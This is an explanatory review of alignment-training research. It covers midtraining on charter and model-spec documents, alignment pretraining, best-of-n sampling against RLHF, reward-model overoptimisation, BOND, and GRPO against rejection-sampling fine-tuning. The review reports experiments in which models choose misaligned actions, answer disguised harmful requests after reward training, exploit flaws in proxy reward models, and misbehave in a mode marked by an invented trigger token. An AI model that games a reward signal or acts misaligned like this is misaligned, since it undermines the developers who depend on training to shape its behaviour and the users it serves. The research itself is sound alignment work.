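When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the charter documents raised charter-following by 53 points over the control. This is good evidence that the content of the documents can determine which motivation a model picks up from fine-tuning. When 2 percent of the examples favoured profit, the difference shrank to 8 points. The midtrained model still chose the charter's crew 13 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the control, but that rate is of little use to a developer who wants the charter followed. In the two Gemma models, the same change reduced the gains from 32 and 43 points to about zero.

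The 164 conflicting examples make up only 2 percent of the fine-tuning data, but they are its only evidence about which motivation applies, because the other 8,028 examples fit either one. When the 164 examples favoured the charter, even the control's rate rose from 37 to 77 percent, although it had not been trained on any documents about the charter. However, midtraining also lost most of its benefit when 10 percent of the examples favoured the charter and another 10 percent favoured profit, so the documents can lose their influence even when the fine-tuning examples don't favour the other side overall.

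The control also changes how the opposite test should be interpreted. After midtraining on profit documents, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, which fell to 46 percent when 2 percent of the examples favoured the charter. The control fell by the same amount, from 55 to 9 percent, so the profit documents raised the rate by 37 points in both cases. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gain shrank from 37 to 6 points.

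More documents did little to protect the charter motivation. With a billion tokens, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 89 percent of the time after ambiguous examples and 17 percent after the 2 percent change, though the team trained no control at that size. Asking the models about the charter didn't reveal the problem. The models that followed it 90 percent and 13 percent of the time knew its rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit. A developer who tested only what the models said would have concluded that midtraining worked in both.

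### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates

Developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want, so they hope that training on documents will teach the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples that favoured the charter. These examples left out two of the charter's seven crew-selection rules, the weekly limit and one tie-breaker, but the midtraining documents covered all seven.

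On the five demonstrated rules, the control did as well as the midtrained model, so the fine-tuning examples alone were enough. On the other two rules, charter documents raised adherence from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The smaller gain could easily be chance, because most conditions had one training run, and four Gemma controls that differed only in how much ordinary text they were trained on ranged from 26 to 43 percent after ambiguous fine-tuning.

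Even the larger gain might come from demonstrations rather than from the model understanding a stated rule. About half of the charter documents contain worked cases, in which a clerk compares several crews and picks one, and these are demonstrations in a different format. To separate the effect of demonstration from that of description, the team replaced the worked cases with the same number of tokens of text that explains the rules without applying them to a decision. Deleting the cases without replacing them would also have reduced the amount of text, so the effects of losing demonstrations and losing text could not have been separated.

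The clearest results come from a version that removed the worked cases for every rule, using the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and ambiguous fine-tuning:

| Midtraining documents | Chose the charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (control) | 22% | 69% |
| Charter, with worked cases | 65% | 29% |
| Charter, descriptions only | 37% | 57% |

Descriptions alone produced 15 points of the 43-point gain. Removing the worked cases from the profit documents made almost no difference, perhaps because "pick the cheapest" is much simpler than a seven-part procedure.

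For the two undemonstrated rules, Baines and colleagues say that removing the worked cases reduced the gain "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in the larger Gemma model. These figures could be the share of the gain that remained or the share that was lost. GLM-4.5-Air's adherence was 53 percent with the worked cases, compared with 19 percent for the control. Without the worked cases, it would be about 44 percent if 0.73 is the share that remained, and about 28 percent if it is the share that was lost. On either reading, part of the gain that seemed to come from explaining the rules in midtraining came from showing them in use.

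A second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, tested rules of syntax instead of motivations. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four rules and omitted four others that the documents covered. The table gives adherence to the four omitted rules after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples.

| Midtraining documents | Gemma 4, 12 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion | GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion |
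|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to model size (22, 56 and 200 million tokens) | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| 40 million tokens for every model | 8% | 26% | 11% |

Larger models seem to generalise much better in the middle row, but this pattern largely disappears in the bottom row, where every model is trained on the same number of document tokens. The largest model's 50 percent is therefore probably due more to its extra documents than to its size. Adherence fell in all six midtrained models after this fine-tuning, and GLM-4.5-Air with 200 million tokens dropped from 75 to 50 percent. Training on some of the rules therefore weakened adherence to the others, although all the adherence that remained still came from the documents.

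### Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning

Baines and colleagues also replaced the last stage with reinforcement learning, which required a model that could already reason. So they midtrained the base version of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and added the resulting weight changes to the public assistant version.

After SFT on ambiguous examples, the model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 40 percent of the time and the control 20 percent, according to the full results table (the main text reports a 34 percent gain). After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 percent, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, but the advantage shrank slightly during training. The model often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes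 quoting them word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

This comparison is not token-matched, because the charter model had 190 million tokens of documents and the control had a budget of 50 million. The mismatch could distort the size of each gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap shrank, since SFT and reinforcement learning began from the same pair of models. The gap may have shrunk because an ambiguous task rewards both motivations equally, so reinforcement learning strengthens whichever one the model already acts on more often.

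The experiments don't rule out better results from other forms of midtraining. The instruction stage used a tenth of the tokens of a full open post-training pipeline and included no RLHF. Baines and colleagues worked from public descriptions of the method and expect that leading AI companies have more effective versions. They conclude that the public evidence is too weak to justify relying on midtraining for the hardest problems in alignment, which is compatible with Anthropic's recipe working well.

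### Documents with the opposite message

The strongest positive result comes from much earlier in training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied the text about AI. One model was also trained on 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, and another on the same amount about AI systems behaving badly. For a third, the team filtered out most text about AI and repeated other text to keep the total the same.

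The test describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. The team wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. These are the rates at which each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
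| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The headline fall from 45 to 9 percent compares models whose total training tokens differ by 1 percent. The comparison between 51 and 9 percent is better because both models were trained on the same amount of extra text about the same subjects. So the behaviour described in the documents clearly mattered before post-training.

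The questions without matching documents rule out simple memorisation of answers, but they resemble the questions with matching documents in format and subject. This similarity seems to matter, because fiction about kind and loyal AI companions worked much less well, even though one such collection had 881 million tokens, compared with about 500 million for the successful documents at the same stage.

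The last column is harder to interpret. It shows misalignment after SFT and DPO, tested with a prompt that described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. Compared with ordinary text, the documents about good behaviour lowered misalignment by 25 points, but the documents about bad behaviour also lowered it by 13, so about half of the gain appeared even with the opposite message. When the team added the documents only in the last 9 percent of training, the results were closer to what would be expected, with misalignment at 42 percent for the documents about bad behaviour and 14 percent for those about good behaviour. Each condition had only one training run, so it's unclear how much of this reversal is chance.

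OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on the same documents. One version trained on 340 million tokens about good behaviour, another on 340 million about bad behaviour, and a baseline skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the versions ranked as expected, but with smaller gaps.

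On most of OpenAI's seven chat tests, the documents about good and bad behaviour produced similar scores, and both did at least as well as the baseline. On one test, the documents about bad behaviour did better. Comparing only the documents about good behaviour with the baseline would have suggested that examples of good behaviour improve alignment. OpenAI suggests that any documents on the topic may make alignment more salient to the model. The extra text itself could also be responsible, because the baseline had less training. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

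### Model Spec Midtraining and its reproduction

Chloe Li and colleagues introduced Model Spec Midtraining in 2026. The method trains a model on documents about a model specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, to shape what the model learns from later fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce two of its results, rebuilding the parts of the code and data that were not public.

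In one experiment, documents link a fondness for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to favour cream cheese. If the method works as intended, the same cheese examples should make one model value affordability more and the other favour America more. But the documents could also have this effect without the cheese examples. To separate the two, let T be the strength of the broader value:

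interaction = [T(documents, examples) − T(no documents, examples)] − [T(documents, no examples) − T(no documents, no examples)]

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model fine-tuned on the cheese examples, and the second is their effect without those examples. Only a positive difference supports the claim that documents change what the examples teach. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve estimates were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not significant. No model showed a strong effect for both values. Documents whose effect doesn't depend on the examples could still be useful to a developer, but they would work in a simpler way.

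The method's safety result held up better. Baines and colleagues re-tested the released models on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found misalignment rates close to the published ones:

| Model | Starting point | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The fine-tuning examples were the same with and without the documents, so they can't explain the 45-point gain on Qwen2.5. But the models trained without the documents skipped that stage entirely, so this comparison doesn't match total tokens. The gain on Qwen3 was only 3 points, partly because fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the misbehaviour.

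The documents also helped when some of the fine-tuning data conflicted with the specification. In the team's own training runs on Qwen2.5, they lowered misalignment from 44 to 6 percent, and from 65 to 31 percent when 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples broke the specification. The gain fell only from 38 points to 34, whereas in the dispatch task most of it vanished. A likely reason is that the other 98 percent of examples here supported the specification instead of being ambiguous. With 20 percent conflicting examples, misalignment in the midtrained model rose to 67 percent, the same as at the starting point.

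Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve, which made the method look more robust. Baines and colleagues traced the flatness to an inconsistency in the original paper. One figure starts the curve at about 50 percent misalignment with no conflicting data, which leaves it little room to rise before it reaches the untreated model's level. Another figure gives 5 percent for the same condition, and the released model scored 3 percent.

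### Documents before training on bad behaviour

Conflict is more severe when later training rewards what the documents forbid. *It's Just a Small Weapon* taught a 20-billion-parameter model a constitution using documents, SFT and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm showed about as much delay, so the rule did not cause the delay.

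In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use documents to limit the damage from bad training data. The documents described a special mode, marked by an invented token, in which an AI system may misbehave. The team then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on dangerous advice, with a system prompt placing it in that mode, and tested it without the prompt.

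The prompts alone might have limited the damage, so one baseline used the same prompts without the documents. It gave risky advice 49 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the model trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 41 and 17 percent, so the documents provided a benefit beyond that of those prompts. But fine-tuning with a plain-language prompt that told the model to give harmful advice reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests, without the 600 million tokens of midtraining. The benefit of the documents also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

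## Best-of-n sampling against reinforcement learning in WebGPT

A developer can use a trained reward model in two ways. RLHF uses it to train the language model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward model on every query. The developer draws n independent responses to the prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n is a natural baseline for RLHF because both methods can start from the same language model and the same information about human preferences. If best-of-n does as well, the gain came from the reward model and didn't require reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, best-of-n needs no extra training and works with almost any model, including one that has already been through RLHF. But the developer must generate and score n responses to every query, whereas RLHF uses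 its extra compute during training.

### 68 percent against 58

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods at OpenAI in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 models to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by searching the web with text commands and quoting passages as references. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The team used the demonstrations for SFT and about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the final reward models. They then either trained the SFT model further with PPO or sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the best.

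The table shows how often people preferred each version of the 175-billion-parameter model to the SFT model giving a single answer.

| Training | One answer | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% (the baseline itself) | 68% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58% | Little better than SFT with best-of-64 |

On the reward models' scale, an answer that leads by x points has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x) of being preferred. A 68 percent preference rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points, and 58 percent to a lead of 0.32. If human preferences follow the scale, people would choose the best-of-64 answer over the reinforcement-learning answer about 61 percent of the time.

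In that comparison, best-of-64 uses far more compute at inference than reinforcement learning. Each best-of-64 answer takes 64 browsing sessions of up to 100 actions, plus 64 scores from a reward model of the same size, while the model trained with reinforcement learning browses once. We therefore can't conclude from the 10-point difference that best-of-n makes better use of the reward model.

The comparisons within each column are fairer, because both models get the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning added 8 points with one answer and very little with 64. A developer who can generate only one answer per question therefore has much more reason to train with it than one who can generate 64.

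The 8-point gap would have been larger if the team had not tuned the SFT baseline. They used human evaluations and reward model scores to choose the number of passes over the demonstrations and the sampling temperature (which sets how random the answers are). This "closed much of the gap we originally saw" between SFT and reinforcement learning. Because the reward model was trained on people's comparisons, using its scores to choose the settings also meant that the SFT baseline benefited a little from those comparisons.

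### Why 64 answers did better

Nakano and colleagues suggest that more attempts may help simply because they use more inference compute. More attempts also help with browsing because a model can't predict which websites will be useful. With 64 sessions, the reward model can compare the results of each. Both explanations depend on the number of samples, so they would apply to any model given 64 attempts.

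The paper's other explanations concern weaknesses in the reinforcement-learning condition. PPO has many settings to tune, and the team could run only a few human evaluations to tune them. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from SFT and best-of-n models, so it may have been more likely to overrate the kinds of answer that reinforcement learning produces, which would be a data confound. The team could have tested this by collecting comparisons of the reinforcement-learning model's answers, retraining the reward model on them and repeating both methods.

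Combining the two methods added so little because both exploit the same reward model, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, so best-of-n sampling has a narrower range of answers to select from.

At the two smaller model sizes, a bug also made reinforcement learning use reward models with unaveraged weights, while best-of-n used versions whose weights were averaged over the course of training. The bug didn't affect the 175-billion-parameter results in the table.

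### More samples or a larger model

A developer with a fixed inference budget can sample more answers or use a larger model. To compare these options cheaply, Nakano and colleagues scored answers with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. Scoring with the reward model that picked the answers would have counted that model's errors as gains.

They also avoided sampling afresh for every value of n. From one batch of N answers, sorted from the lowest to the highest score by the original reward model as S₁ to S_N, the estimated best-of-n score is

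Σ (from i = n to N) [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] · R(Sᵢ)

Here R is the second reward model's score and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. With four answers and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top answer ranks higher in three of them, the next in two and the third in one, so their weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

The compute-efficient choices included 4 samples for the 760-million-parameter model, 16 for the 13-billion one and 64 for the 175-billion one. In general, some best-of-n sampling was worthwhile at a given compute budget, but not too much. If all sessions are equally long, 16 answers from the 13-billion model take about 1.2 times the compute of one answer from the 175-billion model. No option that used less compute beat an efficient one, so the smaller model's 16 attempts should have scored at least as well as the larger model's single attempt.

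The team used these three combinations for its main evaluations, which complicates one of the safety results. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size, which did not happen with plain GPT-3. But the number of samples also rose, from 4 to 64, so model size may not explain the whole increase. The best model's answers were true 75 percent of the time and both true and informative 54 percent of the time. Its lead over GPT-3 also reflects web access and training on demonstrations, and people graded its answers while an automatic metric graded GPT-3's. Scores for the same WebGPT models with a single answer per question would show how much best-of-n contributed.

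### How far best-of-n moves the model

Because the two methods spend compute at different times, researchers have often compared them by KL divergence from the starting model instead. For best-of-n, there is a simple formula:

1. For any response, let u be the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt gets a lower reward. If no two responses tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n responses falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best response is the derivative of this, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response by n·uⁿ⁻¹.
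3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses that best-of-n returns, or ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u).
4. Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average of ln u is −1/n.

This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). For n = 64, it is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats. Quadrupling the inference compute therefore adds only 1.34 nats.

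Early papers treated the formula as exact, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same, but a language model can produce the same answer more than once. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model scores "no" higher. Best-of-64 returns "no" almost every time, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. For long answers, repeats are rare and the bound should be close.

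WebGPT stopped reinforcement learning on its largest model at about 12 nats from the starting model. Best-of-n would need roughly 440,000 samples to move that far. Reinforcement learning moved the model almost four times as far as best-of-64 did but gained less than half as much on the preference scale.

### Equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this difference systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

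The gold score first rose and then fell, because strong optimisation finds responses that the proxy overrates. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β·ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

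Reinforcement learning reached its peak and began to decline at a far higher KL than best-of-n. Best-of-n only reweights responses that the original model already gives, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model produced by the previous step, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that increase may be unrelated to reward. For example, if a model starts opening its answers with a new stock phrase, KL rises but the answers don't improve.

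Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Of two models at 3 nats, one could be past the peak of its curve while the other has barely improved.

The proxy score worked better as a common scale, because the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score. WebGPT's ranking therefore doesn't always hold, and it may partly reflect when the team stopped training. The proxies in this study were also trained on the starting model's responses, so reinforcement learning can produce good results with a reward model that wasn't trained on the new policy's output. But PPO ran mostly on default settings, and a gold reward model may share errors with its proxies that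 people wouldn't make.

### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their mathematical model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

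σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit is set by the smaller of K and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If K is smaller, the developer leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may only exploit errors. Adding comparisons also has steeply diminishing returns. If the achievable gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent.

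The team tested how performance depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. When the labels were noisy, ln M did slightly better than √(ln M). The evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for taking the square root of the logarithm, although √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

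The law held when the team replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights sampled responses as an ideal reinforcement-learning run would. They didn't train a model with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that real training uses KL inefficiently. To compare methods fairly, researchers should also account for how much comparison data each reward model learned from, because more data gives a method a higher ceiling, even at the same KL.

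### When more samples make the answer worse

Best-of-n's extra compute can do harm if the reward model is flawed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound on how far it falls short of a better policy. Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

shortfall ≲ C/n + ε·√n

C is larger when the original model rarely gives the responses that the better policy would, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's responses. As n grows, the left-hand term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good response, but the right-hand term rises because they are also more likely to include one with a badly inflated score. If C is 4 and ε is 0.01, the sum is 0.43 at n = 10, 0.14 at n = 86 and 0.32 at n = 1,000.

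Huang and colleagues also proposed a more cautious method, which gives high-scoring responses more weight without always returning the top one. A separate setting limits how much it relies on the reward model. The table shows how each method changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on school maths problems, with margins of about 1 point either way.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Cautious method |
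|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Choosing from 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one when the weakest reward model ranked them, but much better when the strongest did. A study that tested best-of-n with only one of these reward models could have found either result, depending on which model it used.

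The comparison between the columns is less fair because the cautious method used the best value of its extra setting, while best-of-n used 8,192 samples without tuning that number. The table therefore shows that the cautious method resists over-optimisation, but not that it beats a well-tuned best-of-n.

Block, who worked on that study, returned to the question the following year. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) observe that in the earlier experiments, a tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the cautious method or needed fewer samples. The earlier proof that best-of-n is suboptimal concerned the average true reward, but developers usually train and test with pairwise comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore measured success by win rate and proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal on that measure, up to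 a logarithmic factor.

Best-of-n sampling can still over-optimise if n is too large. A simple proposed change is to draw n responses and return a random one from the top n/M, where M is fixed. With M = 16, the developer would return one of the top 4 out of 64, or one of the top 64 out of 1,024. Raising n then makes the selection more precise without making it more extreme.

The choice between win rate and average true reward matters for safety because a catastrophic response counts as one loss in a win rate, the same as a slightly clumsy one. The average true reward can give it much more weight, so a proof about win rates is less reassuring to a developer who is mainly worried about rare disasters.

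### Distilling best-of-n into the model

A developer can avoid generating n samples for every query by training the model to give the response that best-of-n would have picked. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that several groups have tried this. One of the methods is BOND, which Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind (*BOND*, 2024). It replaces the extra compute on every query with one-off training, which saves compute overall once the model has served enough queries.

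The simplest version samples n responses, keeps the best and fine-tunes on it, but each training example takes a lot of compute when n is large. BOND uses the fact that taking the best of two best-of-2 responses is the same as taking the best of four. The model learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a reference copy of itself, the copy moves towards the improved model, and the process repeats. If each round were perfect, six rounds would reproduce best-of-64. The practical version needs only three samples per prompt at each step, one from the model in training and two from the copy.

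Sessa and colleagues also showed how closely best-of-n is related to RLHF. With u defined as before and no ties, best-of-n gives exactly the distribution that maximises

average of ln u − KL/(n − 1)

This is RLHF's usual objective, with ln u, the logarithm of the response's percentile rank, as the reward. A larger n means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises ln u by 3.9, while moving from the median to the very top raises it by only 0.7, so avoiding bad responses matters much more than finding excellent ones. This is useful for safety as long as the reward model correctly identifies bad responses.

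On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, BOND reached higher rewards at a given KL than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO, did at any of four penalty strengths. Unequal sampling weakens this comparison, because BOND drew three samples per prompt at each step and REINFORCE drew two, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal sampling compute. The reward also came from the model whose score both methods were trained to increase, so BOND's higher reward at equal KL could partly reflect more over-optimisation.

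Google used BOND for its Gemma 1.1 models, and the 7-billion-parameter version beat a Mistral model of the same size on safety and instruction following. That result doesn't isolate BOND's effect, because the two models came from different developers. A cleaner test would have people compare answers from BOND, REINFORCE with the same training compute as BOND, and best-of-n sampling, with all three methods starting from the same SFT model and using the same reward model.

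## Choosing what to hold equal: reinforcement learning against rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Two conditions can match exactly on one measure of training effort and differ several-fold on another, so a fair comparison requires choosing which measure to hold equal. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and reports an unusually complete budget for both. The task was counting, so the result doesn't indicate which method would make a model safer, but developers use both methods in safety training. Anthropic, for example, used a form of RFT when it fine-tuned Claude on honeypot responses filtered for good behaviour. Counting problems have one correct answer that a program can check, so errors in a reward model can't affect the comparison.

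### Two ways to learn from the model's own responses

Each problem applies a series of operations to a range of integers. In one, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones and then the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and report the lower of the two middle values. The correct answer is 652.

For RFT, Chaudhry sampled all 192 responses to each prompt from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, before training it. A program removed the wrong answers and exact duplicates, and Chaudhry then trained the model on the rest using LoRA.

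The reinforcement-learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt from the current version of the model. Chaudhry used groups of eight.
2. Give each response a reward r, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Compute each response's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
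4. Make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO therefore also learns from the wrong answers, which RFT discards.

If all eight answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model. GRPO's objective therefore also filters the data. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the chance of a group with both right and wrong answers is

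1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of eight samples contains both successes and failures is 99 percent when p is 0.5, 34 percent when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 8 percent when p is 0.01. GRPO learns only from such mixed groups, so it learns mostly from prompts of medium difficulty, and which prompts those are changes as the model improves. In Chaudhry's runs on prompts of mixed difficulty, the share of groups with no effect rose from 26–29 percent in the first 25 steps to 61–70 percent in the last 25.

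GRPO's built-in filter changes which prompts it trains on, and this may confound the comparison with RFT. If the filter explains GRPO's results, RFT should do about as well when it trains on the same filtered prompts.

### Equal rollouts and unequal budgets

Chaudhry ran both methods on three sets of prompts. The easy set had 100 prompts that the base model usually solved. The mixed set had 100 prompts, divided about equally between easy, medium and hard. The curated set kept the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, which makes GRPO's filter explicit. These are the budgets per training run for the easy and mixed sets:

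| | RFT, mixed | GRPO, mixed | RFT, easy | GRPO, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rollouts sampled | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Rollouts used in training | 7,961 | 19,200 | 13,834 | 19,200 |
| Training tokens | 15.9 million | 23.0 million | 47.2 million | 12.4 million |
| Training steps | 1,992 | 300 | 6,920 | 300 |
| GPU-hours | 7.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 15.5 |

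The two methods match only in prompts and rollouts. On the mixed prompts, GRPO trained on 1.4 times as many tokens as RFT but took less than a sixth as many steps. Comparing step counts is not very informative, because each GRPO step covered 64 responses and each RFT step covered 16. RFT also went over its data several times, while GRPO used each response once.

The ratio is different again in FLOPs, where GRPO on the mixed prompts used roughly one and a half times as many as RFT. At six FLOPs per parameter per token for training and two for generation, GRPO used about 184 million FLOPs per parameter. RFT used 95 million for training, plus 19 to 38 million for sampling if the base model's responses averaged 500 to 1,000 tokens. LoRA skips part of the training computation for both methods, which barely changes the ratio. In GPU-hours the ratio is almost four, but RFT's figure leaves out its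 initial sampling, which Chaudhry metered separately.

GRPO outperformed RFT on the easy prompts even though RFT trained on nearly four times as many tokens. This is evidence against attributing GRPO's advantage on the mixed prompts to its greater compute, a possibility that the mixed-prompt results alone leave open.

### GRPO's lead over a tuned baseline

Chaudhry tuned the baseline, RFT, more than the new method, GRPO, reversing the usual imbalance. Chaudhry tried RFT settings in 27 training runs, covering three learning rates and three numbers of passes for each set of prompts, and kept the settings that scored best on 100 validation problems. For GRPO, Chaudhry took the recipe almost unchanged from *Learning from Less* (2026), an earlier study of the same counting task, and did no further search. GRPO may still have benefited from tuning done in that study.

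The sweep also included RFT runs of eight passes over the mixed data, or about 32 million tokens, which is more than GRPO used. None of these runs beat the best four-pass run on the validation problems. If the discarded runs count towards the budget, RFT on the mixed prompts took 29.1 GPU-hours and GRPO took 27.1.

The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three seeds. The untrained base model scored 67.3 percent.

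| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Chaudhry registered only the curated comparison before training. The 95 percent interval for GRPO's lead in that comparison is 6.7 to 15.1 points. GRPO had 19,200 rollouts there and RFT had 14,016, but the extra rollouts are unlikely to explain the lead, because it was almost as large on the other two sets, where both methods had the same number of rollouts.

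A more serious worry is that RFT hardly improved on the base model, so GRPO may have beaten a weak version of it. RFT kept every correct response, but the model rarely solved hard prompts, so only 595 of the 7,961 mixed training responses came from hard prompts, although a third of the prompts were hard. GRPO sampled eight responses for each prompt it drew, whatever its difficulty, so the two methods trained on different mixes of examples even though they used the same prompts. Hard problems accounted for 85 percent of GRPO's gain from the mixed set. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of responses per prompt might narrow the gap.

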